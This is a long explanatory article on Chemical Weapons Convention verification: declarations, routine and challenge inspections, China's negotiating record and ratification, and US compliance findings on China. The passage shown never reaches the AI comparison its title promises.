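# China and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention: why it accepted them, and what that suggests for AI

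## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention open to inspectors?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Members must destroy any they hold and destroy or convert the plants that made them. The treaty opened for signature in 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it from The Hague. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 193 member states and noted that the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. In 2024, 200 of 229 inspections took place at civilian chemical sites. China ratified the treaty in April 1997 and says it has since received more inspections than any other member, most of them at civilian sites.

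The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) counts as one unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and amounts that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes in Article II include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and military uses unconnected with chemical weapons. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's lists, and water companies buy it by the tonne, but an army that loads it into a shell to poison people has made a chemical weapon.

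The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that members must report and inspectors may check, but under its *Annex on Chemicals* these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The ban depends on the purpose for which a chemical is made, so it covers a new poison from the day someone makes it as a weapon. This matters because members first amended the lists only in 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The drawback is that no instrument detects purpose, so inspectors have to infer it from quantities, equipment and paperwork.

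Three bodies make up the OPCW. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which adopts the annual budget, including the number of industry inspections for the year. The Executive Council, made up of 41 elected member states, considers suspected breaches. The Technical Secretariat ("the Secretariat" below) is the permanent staff, led by a Director-General, and employs the inspectors. Each member state also has its own National Authority, a government office that collects information from companies and escorts inspectors.

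### What members must declare

Inspection starts from what a government reports about itself. Within 30 days of joining, a member must declare any chemical weapons, any former production facility that operated at any time since 1 January 1946, and its civilian work with the listed chemicals. It then updates the civilian part every year. In *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for a seminar that China hosted in Beijing, Tanzman and Kellman (2000) called these declarations "a backbone" of the verification scheme.

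The lists, called schedules, run from chemicals with almost no civilian use (Schedule 1) to those that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. The figures in the table come mainly from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annexes have the same legal force as the main text, so the Verification Annex's figures are binding.

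| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | Any declared facility | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and also a precursor of mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical (thiodiglycol: 1 tonne) | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes (thiodiglycol: 10 tonnes) | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
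| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| OCPF | Methanol | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |

The notice and visit length for Schedule 1 come from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for British firms. The Convention exempts laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year of a Schedule 1 chemical for research or medicine from both declaration and inspection. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is about ten times the declaration threshold, which is the rule of thumb given in *Thresholds*, a page by India's National Authority (NACWC). The rule doesn't hold for Schedule 3, where the ratio is below seven,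 or for most other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), which become open to inspection at the same 200 tonnes at which they must be declared.

Governments also report less about lower-risk sites. For a Schedule 2 site, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to report the actual amounts made, used, imported and exported, the purpose, and each plant's production capacity. For a Schedule 3 site, they can give amounts as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. For an OCPF, they report little more than the name, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and output range.

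Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) made up 4,441 of the 5,072 sites open to inspection at the end of 2024. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says they are included because an owner could easily misuse such a plant to make weapons. The treaty delayed their inspections until three years after it took effect, and the United States told its industry in the Federal Register (1999) to expect them from 29 April 2000.

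### One inspection, from notice to final report

The British government has published a full account of how visits to Schedule 2 plants work. At least 48 hours before the team reaches the plant, the Director-General notifies the National Authority of the site, the airport, the arrival time and the inspectors' names. The government has one hour to acknowledge the notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may refuse an inspector without giving a reason, but only before it has notice of a visit.

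Two to four inspectors usually come. At the airport, which the treaty calls the "point of entry", British officials read the inspection mandate and check the team's equipment against an approved list. They have 12 hours from the team's arrival to get the inspectors to the site.

The inspection begins with a briefing from the company. The treaty limits this to three hours, and the UK government says one hour is usually enough. The inspectors need the briefing because they arrive knowing little about the site, and the declaration does not describe the manufacturing process. They may then tour the site before proposing a plan of what they want to see.

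The physical inspection centres on the declared plant. Inspectors look at where raw materials arrive, follow the feed lines to the outside of the reaction vessels, and go on to control equipment, storage and waste treatment. They may not operate anything themselves. They can interview staff with a government representative present, and they can ask for photographs, which the hosts take. Other usual stops include disused plants, laboratories, first-aid rooms and security offices. First-aid rooms are relevant because a site that handles something much more toxic than it has declared will presumably have taken precautions to protect its workers, and those are hard to hide. The features that the Chemical Weapons Convention treats as marks of a weapons plant include special air filtering, containment enclosures and safety shields.

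Inspectors also use a plant's records to do a mass balance, which checks that all of a chemical is accounted for. Suppose the plant started the year with an empty tank, made 50 tonnes, processed 8 and sold 40. The other two tonnes should be in storage or in the waste and loss records, and if they are in neither, the company has to explain the gap. At a Schedule 2 site, the team checks the three previous calendar years against production logs, invoices, customs papers and stock counts. At Schedule 3 and OCPF sites it checks one year, although the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors access to records there only where they and the inspected state agree that it would help.

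Sampling is the most direct test, but it is rare, so most inspections rely on what inspectors see and on the plant's records. Plant staff take the sample while inspectors watch, and it is analyzed on site if possible. Samples sent off site go to at least two OPCW-designated laboratories. The treaty text says that sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites. However, only 6 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included sampling, according to the OPCW, although 42 were at Schedule 2 sites. The number that included sampling was 11 in both 2015 and 2016.

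Throughout the visit, the company can protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. It may also ask for random selective access, in which inspectors see only a set number of buildings or files but choose which ones. Because the plant cannot predict their selection, it cannot safely hide anything in the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the fullest version of these rules for challenge inspections, where a state that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it is unrelated to the suspicion behind the inspection. The UK government advises firms to use managed access sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious and brings more questions.

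Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team writes up its preliminary findings and goes through them with the hosts. The team leader signs the document, and a government representative countersigns to acknowledge having seen it. A final report is due within 10 days, though in British experience it usually takes about two weeks. The government may attach comments, and the whole file, which stays confidential, must reach the Director-General within 30 days.

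The reports use three grades of problem:

- **Gather further information** covers small errors, such as a wrong address or the wrong number of plants. The government corrects them in its next declaration.
- **An issue requiring further attention** is a substantial omission or inaccuracy, for instance a plant that should have been in the declaration and was not. It stays open until the government acts, typically by resubmitting the declaration.
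- **An uncertainty** means that the inspectors could not do their job. Either the records were too poor for a mass balance, or the team did not get enough access to confirm that the site was free of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Of the findings an inspection can produce, only an "uncertainty" puts a state's compliance in question. The Director-General must then ask the government for clarification and, if that does not resolve the uncertainty, inform the Executive Council without delay. In 2024 the Secretariat recorded no uncertainties. It recommended further information after 108 inspections and recorded issues requiring further attention after 11.

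### What a routine visit can establish

A clean report on a Schedule 2 site supports the conclusions that inspectors found no sign of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that quantities matched the declaration, and that nobody had diverted the declared chemicals to weapons. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the treaty has inspectors check only that activities match the declaration and that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent. A government that made nerve agent in a declared plant would therefore risk an inspection on a few days' notice.

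A site's chance of being inspected depends on its category. In 2024, the Secretariat inspected 18% of eligible Schedule 2 sites but only 3% of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). At 137 inspections a year across 4,441 sites, an OCPF would be inspected about once every 32 years on average. The treaty also caps the number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a country can receive each year.

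Routine inspections cannot show that a country has no undeclared sites. Inspectors choose from a list that the inspected government wrote, so a factory missing from the list is never selected. Inspectors do sometimes find an undeclared plant inside a declared site, but at a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF they can go beyond the declared plants only as far as the government agrees. I would not treat a year without uncertainties as strong evidence that nobody cheats, because a government that was cheating would presumably keep accurate records at its declared plants.

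Syria is the clearest example of the risk in trusting a state's own list of sites. After joining, it amended its initial declaration 20 times, and by the end of 2024 it had added a weapons production facility and four research sites. It disclosed these in response to a special OPCW team set up to question the declaration, not as a result of routine industry visits.

Declarations can still expose a cheat indirectly, because other members report their side of the same trade. But Tanzman and Kellman warned in 2000 that if many governments file late or carelessly, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise". Discrepancies are common. The OPCW found them in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold that members declared for 2023.

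### Challenge inspections

The treaty allows inspections of undeclared sites through challenge inspections. One member names a site in another member's territory, declared or not, explains its suspicion, and asks the OPCW to inspect it. The Secretariat does not use its computer to choose the site. No national of either state may serve on the inspection team, though the accusing state may send an observer.

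The government gets only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but it can delay access to the site for much longer. If it disputes the site's boundary, it has up to 36 hours after the team arrives in the country to bring the inspectors to the perimeter, and the two sides can then negotiate for another 72. Access must follow within 108 hours of arrival. Including the 12 hours' notice, a government that uses all its time has five days before inspectors get access, the same as the minimum notice for an OCPF.

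The difference is that the site is monitored for most of that period. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the government must start recording every vehicle that leaves. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over monitoring the exits. They can inspect departing vehicles under managed access and sample air, soil and waste water. They may not search people or private passenger cars on the way out, so someone could still carry out a small item. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours. The government may shield matters of national security, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it from using that right to conceal a breach.

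No member has yet requested or received a challenge inspection, according to a UK government guide updated since 2023, and the OPCW confirms that none was requested in 2024. Britain and some other members have held practice runs, and the Secretariat continues to train for a real inspection. When chemical attacks were alleged in Syria and later in Ukraine, the OPCW used other arrangements, sending experts to Syria on a fact-finding mission and to Ukraine on a technical visit that Ukraine had requested.

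## What did China ask for in the negotiations, and how did it come to ratify?

Negotiators took years to agree on challenge inspections, which no member of the Convention has ever used, and China had doubts about them to the end. The negotiations took place in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for arms control treaties. The Conference adopts texts by consensus, so any of its members could have blocked the Convention's text. China took its seat in 1980 and stayed outside the three groups in which other members coordinated (Western, East European, and a "Group of 21" made up mostly of non-aligned countries).

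By early 1992 the Conference wanted to finish the treaty within the year. Speaking for China, Hu (1992, *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting*) named some of the questions still open: challenge inspection, verification of civilian industry, the Executive Council, abandoned chemical weapons, and Article XI, on trade. China also had an older demand that the United States and the Soviet Union destroy their stockpiles first.

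### The largest stockpiles

In the early 1980s China mostly raised chemical weapons to criticise the Soviet Union, and it supported outside investigation when the target was another country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012), a list of dated events drawn mainly from news reports, records that China voted in December 1980 for a UN team of experts to investigate alleged chemical attacks by the Soviet Union and Vietnam. In 1982 China accused the Soviet Union of chemical warfare in Afghanistan.

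By 1984 China had submitted its own proposals to the Conference. In 1987 its chief delegate, Fan Guoxiang, said that states must declare and destroy their stockpiles and production plants under international verification. In the same speech he asked for protection of the chemical industry's commercial and technical secrets. China held to both points for the rest of the talks.

China also kept pressing the two superpowers to act first. In February 1990 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Li Zhaoxing, said they bore "a special responsibility" and "should take the lead in practical actions". Two months later Hou Zhitong, China's disarmament ambassador, complained that they had offered only a vague intention to cut part of their arsenals over a long period. China gave up little by making this demand, since its delegation had told a conference in Canberra in 1989 that it neither possessed nor produced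 chemical weapons, a claim the next section examines.

China got a ban that applies to everyone, but the superpowers did not have to go first. The treaty gives every possessor the same ten years to destroy its weapons, and the main late change to that timetable favoured the possessors. In February 1992 Russia's foreign minister told the Conference on Disarmament that his country would have serious problems meeting the deadline. Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the chemical weapons committee, gave his answer in the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). Possessors could start later and destroy less in the early years, as long as they caught up by the end. If they still missed the deadline, the full membership could vote to give them an extension.

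The final treaty limited extensions to five years, so the latest possible deadline was 29 April 2012, which the United States also missed, by eleven years.

States without stockpiles did better on the question of who would pay. Some delegations wanted all members to share the cost of verifying destruction, since everyone's security would benefit. All the developing countries refused, and von Wagner's draft required the states that had weapons to destroy to pay for it.

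### Weapons abandoned abroad

Japan's army used poison gas in China during the Second World War and left large numbers of chemical shells behind. China wanted the treaty to make Japan remove them, although its conference papers referred only to "a foreign State". Other delegations had asked for facts, and China supplied them in *Some information on discovered chemical weapons abandoned in China*, a Conference on Disarmament paper dated 18 February 1992.

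Nine days later Hu told the Conference that China had found about 2.3 million abandoned munitions and had destroyed or begun treating some 300,000 of them. It had also found about 120 tons of toxic agents. Preliminary figures showed more than 2,000 direct victims. Hu admitted that most of the munitions were still buried and that nobody could verify their number without digging. In 1996 a Japanese team had estimated that there were only 700,000.

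Disarmament treaties normally require each state to destroy any weapons on its own territory. Under that rule, China would have had to pay to destroy Japanese shells. Many delegations wanted this, while others replied that it would "punish the victim".

China's solution, issued as the Conference on Disarmament's *Proposals on the Issue of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1992), had these parts:

- Each state would destroy all the chemical weapons it had abandoned on another state's territory. The two governments could work out the practical arrangements between themselves.
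- The rule would cover weapons abandoned "in the past or in the future", in war or otherwise, without the host's consent.
- Both sides would declare what they knew. The abandoning state would have to report when, where and what it had left behind.
- Weapons already found when the treaty took effect would have to go within five years, and later finds within two years of discovery.
- If the abandoning state was unknown or outside the treaty, the new organisation would help the host destroy the weapons.

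China argued that a treaty of unlimited duration had to deter states from abandoning chemical weapons in the future as well as settle past cases. If the victim had to clean up, a state could use chemical weapons abroad and leave the rest behind without paying to remove them. The proposal also committed China to give international inspectors access to the abandoned weapons it found, so on this subject China itself was asking for inspections on its own soil.

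Japan's ambassador, Mitsuro Donowaki, rejected the proposal because it was aimed at his country. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he said that Japan would take responsibility for its army's weapons and settle the matter directly with China. That April, China demanded publicly for the first time that Japan deal with the weapons.

China won most of this argument. The treaty requires the abandoning state to provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility" and other resources, and requires only "appropriate co-operation" from the host. Under Article I, a state must destroy "chemical weapons" on its own territory, but "all chemical weapons" that it abandoned on another member's. According to the Conference on Disarmament, negotiators needed that difference in wording to reach a compromise. China also got the provision on help for cases where the abandoning state is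 unknown or not a member.

China had to accept a start date of 1 January 1925, which still covers all the chemical weapons Japan left there. It lost more on the timetable, because the final text applied the general ten-year deadline instead of the five and two years China had asked for. Japan has also missed the ten-year deadline, as a later section describes.

### Free trade and inspected factories

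China's third demand was for free trade in chemicals among the treaty's members. It was aimed at the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials and equipment, and that does not include China. In a declaration made when it signed the treaty, China called for the abolition of all export controls "inconsistent with the Convention". The declaration appears in the treaty's entry in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database, under the title *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*.

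Some delegations wanted no separate export controls between members once the treaty was in force, while others defended each state's sovereign right to control its own exports. Von Wagner moved the text towards the first group's position. He deleted the qualifier "as far as possible" from an earlier draft's instruction to members to avoid hampering economic development, and he added language against restrictions in other international agreements.

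According to the Conference on Disarmament's note, he reasoned that inspecting industry would build confidence that nobody was making chemical weapons, and that other controls meant to stop their spread would then lose their legitimacy. States could still control exports for unrelated reasons. On this view, a country that wanted freer trade had a reason to want its chemical plants inspected.

China got a principle it could cite. The final Article XI forbids members to keep trade restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". But each government can decide for itself which restrictions are incompatible, and the Australia Group continued to operate.

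China also objected to how many factories the treaty would open to inspection. On 21 August 1992 Hou Zhitong told the committee that China supported the draft in general, but that an "extremely large number" of plants with no relevance to chemical weapons would have to make declarations and accept verification. He expected "grave difficulties" for the chemical industries of developing countries. He called the inclusion of facilities for "space chemistry" totally unreasonable.

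Hou was objecting to the outcome of a long dispute over the scope of inspections. Negotiators had argued over whether inspections should be "deep and narrow" or "broad and shallow", and whether they should be limited to plants making the listed chemicals. Von Wagner chose breadth, so the draft covered the other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) described in the previous section. To make that acceptable, he set a fairly high tonnage threshold, limited inspectors' access, and delayed these inspections until the fourth year.

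This was China's clearest defeat. But Hou spoke only five days before the committee's last meeting, and China did not use its power to block the text. The Conference on Disarmament adopted it on 3 September 1992.

### The bargain over challenge inspections

The idea of mandatory challenge inspections came from the United States. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva under which states would give inspectors an "open invitation", agreeing in advance to open sites at short notice with no right to refuse. People soon called this "anytime, anywhere" inspection, but it covered only military sites and sites that a government owned or controlled. On its face, the draft would have exposed nearly every chemical plant in a state-owned economy such as China's, while leaving out many private American firms.

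The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once. The draft still became the basis for the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister reversed his country's position and accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal.

That did not settle the details, and the United States itself was slow to decide how much access to allow to its own sites. The purpose of the inspections was also unclear. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that negotiators first imagined them as dramatic measures of last resort, and that their scope had been particularly hard to agree on.

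The table's middle column shows the range of positions the Conference on Disarmament recorded in June 1992, and the right-hand column shows the final treaty's terms.

| Question | What delegations wanted | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a request? | Nobody; or the Executive Council, but only by consensus; or no inspection unless two-thirds of the Council approves | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes against it |
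| How long may the inspected state take to prepare? | A few hours, 72 hours or 144 hours; one suggestion was six months | Up to 120 hours from notice to access |
| How much may inspectors see? | Almost everything; or everything except what managed access protects; or, in exceptional cases, only the view from an aircraft | Managed access |
| May the accusing state send an observer? | Yes, as a right; or no, because it infringes sovereignty | Yes, but the inspected state may refuse, and the report records the refusal |
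| Is there a limit on requests? | Quotas; or no quotas | No quotas |
| Who judges the result? | The Council, by formal decision; or nobody formally | The Council reviews whether there was a breach and whether the request was an abuse |

The note does not name the delegations behind each position, so it is unclear how much China asked for on each point. Judging by its own statements, China was among the delegations that feared inspections could be abused. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported in 1997 that China had hesitated to sign because it thought others could use inspections to interfere in its domestic affairs.

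The bargain centred on the Council's vote. Under the two-thirds proposal, an inspection could start only after the Council had approved it. Approval would take 28 of the Council's 41 votes, so a state could avoid inspection if 14 friendly members voted no or stayed away.

The treaty instead lets an inspection go ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. A request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and the Secretariat starts preparing immediately. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed.

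This vote would probably stop only a request that almost every government finds absurd. Ambassadors from every region would have to meet, get instructions from their capitals and agree by a large majority within half a day. China therefore got a safeguard against abuse but could not expect to control it.

China gets more useful protection from managed access and from the five days a government can take before it lets inspectors in, though no member has the right to refuse an inspection. China can also turn away the accuser's observer, but the refusal is recorded. If the Council finds that a request was abusive, it must consider whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

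### From signature to ratification

The UN General Assembly approved the treaty without a vote on 30 November 1992, as *Assembly commends chemical weapons ban, reviews nuclear, security items* (1993) reported. China announced on 16 December that it would sign, and did so in Paris on 13 January 1993, the day the treaty opened for signature, along with the United States, Russia and Japan. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said that the treaty was "not perfect" and had drawbacks, "especially concerning verification", but he hoped they would be remedied in practice.

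Within months China faced the kind of accusation it feared. The United States suspected that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and kept it out of the Persian Gulf until its cargo could be inspected. A joint Chinese and Saudi team began searching the ship on 28 August 1993 and found no such ingredients. The shipping company demanded $12.93 million in compensation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the United States refused to pay. The search was not an inspection under the treaty, which was not yet in force, but it showed that a mistaken accusation could be expensive.

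Over the next four years China wrote the domestic rules it would need as a member. It adopted its Regulations on Controlled Chemicals on 27 December 1995, followed by a list of controlled chemicals in 1996 and detailed rules for carrying out the regulations in 1997. In July 1996 its delegate in The Hague, Huang Yu, repeated China's old complaint about the superpowers, criticising the United States and Russia for their lack of commitment to destroying their stockpiles.

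By then the treaty was close to taking effect without either of them. It would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997.

China deposited its ratification on 25 April. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had to approve ratification separately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology dates that approval to 25 April as well, but it cites only an OPCW membership list. Such lists record when governments deposited their ratifications, so the committee may have voted earlier.

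The United States ratified on the same day, after a Senate vote the day before. China may have been waiting for Washington, which would fit its long-standing demand that the big possessors go first. But a shared deadline could also explain the timing. Verdragenbank lists twelve states that ratified between 25 and 28 April, including Kenya, Malta and South Korea. Russia did not ratify until 5 November, so China did not wait for both superpowers.

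China attached a second declaration to its ratification in 1997. In its first, in 1993, it had said that members should not abuse challenge inspections. It now repeated this and added that it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse of the verification provisions that endangered "its sovereignty and security". This suggests that China had become more worried about inspections, or at least more willing to say so. It also called on the countries with the largest arsenals to ratify without delay. On trade, it no longer demanded the abolition of export controls and asked only that the treaty become the "effective legal basis" for regulating trade in chemicals.

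### What original members gained

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still points out, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), that China was one of the treaty's 87 original members. A state that ratified once the treaty was in force became a member only after 30 days. Cuba deposited its ratification papers on 29 April, the day the treaty took effect, so it had to wait until 29 May.

That month mattered because the Conference of the States Parties had to hold its first session within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. The states present would elect the first Executive Council, appoint the Director-General and approve the first budget. Only citizens of member states could serve as inspectors or other Secretariat staff. Down To Earth reported at the time that only founding members would sit on the first Council.

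Founding members still had to win election to the Council, but the rules favoured a country like China. The Council's composition was one of the most disputed subjects in the talks. In early 1992 most delegations wanted about 30 seats, but the number grew to 41 as they tried to satisfy every region. Countries with large chemical industries also argued that they should have a larger say because they would bear most of the burden of inspections. The treaty therefore gives Asia nine seats and reserves four of them, as a rule, for the members with the region's most significant chemical industries.

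Early membership also gave China a vote on the inspections that Hou had opposed. The treaty let the Conference of the States Parties decide, in its third year, whether to change the plan for inspecting OCPFs. The members left the plan in place.

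## What did China declare about its past programme, and who doubts it?

China's legislature approved ratification in 1996, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). In 1997 China, a founding member of the convention, told the OPCW that it had once run a small offensive programme and had since dismantled it.

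### The 1997 declaration

The declaration is not public, but several summaries of it are. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview* says that China declared small-scale plants for making chemical warfare agents, and that these plants have since been "verifiably destroyed". The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) adds that China said it had eliminated its "facilities, stockpile and materials" and had kept a capacity for defensive research. China thus declared no remaining weapons of its own, but the wording implies that it once had some.

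China said in Canberra in 1989 that it neither possessed nor produced chemical weapons. The statement was in the present tense, so it could still have been true if China had already stopped production and disposed of its stock. But it left out the earlier programme, which China disclosed only when the treaty obliged it to.

Neither summary gives the number of plants, their locations, what they made, or when inspectors confirmed their destruction. The treaty required such plants to be destroyed by April 2007. The gaps in the summaries follow from the treaty's confidentiality rules. Other member governments routinely receive a state's declarations, but the state that supplies the information can classify it. Even the United States did not at first receive a complete copy of China's declaration.

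American reports also differ on when China made its declaration. In 2005 the State Department dated it to 1997 and called it on time, but its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) gives 1998. The earlier date is more likely, because the deadline for founding members was 29 May 1997.

More is public about China's defensive programme, which the treaty permits. China has reported on it to the OPCW every year since 2002. Its army has had an Anti-Chemical Warfare Corps since 1950, which trains for chemical and nuclear attacks and accidents. The military's Institute of Chemical Defence runs China's "single small-scale facility". Each member may have one such site to make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, for instance to test masks and detectors, and may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. OPCW staff made a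 technical visit to the Chinese facility in June 2019, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Two Chinese military laboratories also analyse samples for the OPCW. The OPCW designated one, at the Institute of Chemical Defence, in 1998 and the other, at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, in 2007.

### American findings from 1998 to 2012

Nearly all the public doubts about China's declaration have come from the US government. Each year the State Department reports to Congress on whether other countries comply with their arms control agreements. It also writes a separate report on chemical weapons, called the Condition (10)(C) report, which the Senate required when it approved the Convention. Both reports have classified versions, so outsiders can read the conclusions but often not the evidence.

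After reviewing the full declaration, American officials raised what they called "anomalies and shortcomings" with China in December 1998. They were still waiting for answers when the State Department wrote its report for 1999.

The findings then changed every few years. In the table, those up to 2005 come from the U.S. State Department's 2005 report, those for 2010 and 2012 from NTI, and the 2011 finding from the department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011).

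| Report | Finding on China |
|---|---|
| For 1999 | No judgment possible until China answers |
| June 2003 | China has an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile |
| August 2005 | China can mobilise its industry to make chemical weapons, but there is too little information to say whether it does offensive research. It has not acknowledged past transfers, which is a violation, and may not have declared all its facilities |
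| July 2010 | The United States cannot confirm that China has fully declared or explained its past production, what became of the agents, and any transfer to another country |
| August 2011 | China's declaration of its past programme is accurate, including production and what became of the agents. One question remains about a chemical at a drug factory |
| March 2012 | No issue listed |

The 2003 finding was by far the most serious, since a hidden stockpile or an offensive programme would break the treaty's central ban. In 2005 the State Department no longer mentioned a stockpile, but it said outright that China was in violation over past transfers, which it had not done in 2003.

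The finding about mobilisation is less serious than it sounds, because any country with a large chemical industry could turn some of it to making weapons. In 2011 the U.S. State Department said it would treat such a capacity as a breach only if a government built or kept it to make weapons. Without direct evidence of intent, it would look for signs such as production methods that made no commercial sense. It published no evidence of such signs in China in 2005 or 2011.

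The 2011 finding removed most of the basis for suspecting a hidden stockpile, because the United States now accepted China's account of the agents it had made and what had happened to them. But the State Department did not say what had changed in the 13 months since July 2010. China may have answered the questions, or American analysts may have reconsidered their own evidence.

This record is a reason to treat all the American findings with caution, including the favourable one. Over eight years the State Department went from alleging offensive research and a possible hidden stockpile to accepting China's account of its past, and it published little of the evidence for either view.

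### The drug factory

The remaining question in 2011 was about civilian industry. A Chinese drug factory had spilled nitrogen mustard 2 (HN2), a blistering agent on Schedule 1, and China had not declared the chemical or the factory.

Drug makers can have an innocent reason to produce HN2. It forms in one step of a manufacturing process and the next step uses it up, which the OPCW calls "captive use". In 2005 the OPCW's members agreed that governments must count such a chemical when working out what to declare if it is stable long enough for someone to separate it out.

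Denmark had a problem with the same chemical at about the same time. A Danish company had made HN2 while producing ketobemidone, a painkiller for children with cancer who are allergic to natural opiates. One batch put the company over the treaty's limit of 10 kg a year and was made in a vessel larger than the 100 litres allowed, so the plant may have met the legal definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The Danish government itself reported the problem to the OPCW in May 2010 and ordered the company to stop. The State Department praised the government for acting openly.

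In China's case, the State Department wrote only that information about the spill had "come to light" and asked whether China should have declared the chemical. It did not accuse China of making a weapon. The Danish case suggests that China probably made a reporting error, but routine inspections would have missed it because inspectors choose from declared sites.

### The barrels in Albania

There is still no public answer on whether China transferred chemical weapons to other countries. The best-known physical evidence comes from Albania, which discovered an old stockpile of 16,678 kg of chemical agent in the early 2000s and declared it. Some of the barrels had Chinese lettering, but nobody found documents showing where the agent had come from.

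China is a plausible supplier because it was communist Albania's main ally until the late 1970s. But lettering on a barrel only suggests where the barrel was made or labelled. It doesn't establish who produced the agent inside, who shipped it, or whether the Chinese government approved.

If China did supply the agent, it should have declared it in 1997. Article III of the treaty requires each member to declare whether it has transferred or received any chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, directly or indirectly, and to give details. The People's Republic was founded in 1949, so any transfer it made would fall within this period. The duty applies even if the weapons no longer exist.

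The State Department's findings on China have never publicly connected Albania's stockpile to China's alleged transfers. In 2005 the department commended Albania for declaring the stockpile and, in a separate chapter, found China in violation for not acknowledging "past transfers", without naming a recipient. In 2011 it referred to a possible transfer "to another country" and added that China was unlikely to provide information. Albania may be that country, but this is an inference.

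Such a transfer would have little military importance today. Albania's stockpile was about 0.04% of the roughly 40,000 tonnes that Russia declared, and Albania finished destroying it in 2007. The omission would matter more because it would cast doubt on China's declarations, and routine inspection depends on governments reporting accurately. China also has a reason to stay silent. It describes itself as a victim of chemical weapons that has always wanted them banned, so admitting that it had supplied them to an ally would be embarrassing.

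The United States has treated Iran much more severely in a similar case. In 2011 Libya declared 517 artillery shells and 8 aerial bombs containing a total of 1.3 tonnes of mustard agent. American officials concluded that Iran had supplied them in 1987, and the United States cites Iran's failure to declare that transfer as one of its grounds for finding Iran in breach of the treaty. Yet by 2011 the United States no longer described China's silence as a violation. It may have had better evidence against Iran or cared more about an Iranian breach, but its public reports do not show which.

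### Drugs and toxins

The United States raised a new objection in 2021, unrelated to the old programme. It said it could not certify China's compliance because of research on "pharmaceutical-based agents" and toxins. Pharmaceutical-based agents are drugs, or chemicals related to drugs, that could also serve as weapons. The main example is fentanyl, a very strong opioid painkiller that could knock people out or stop them breathing if spread as an aerosol. Toxins are poisons that living things produce.

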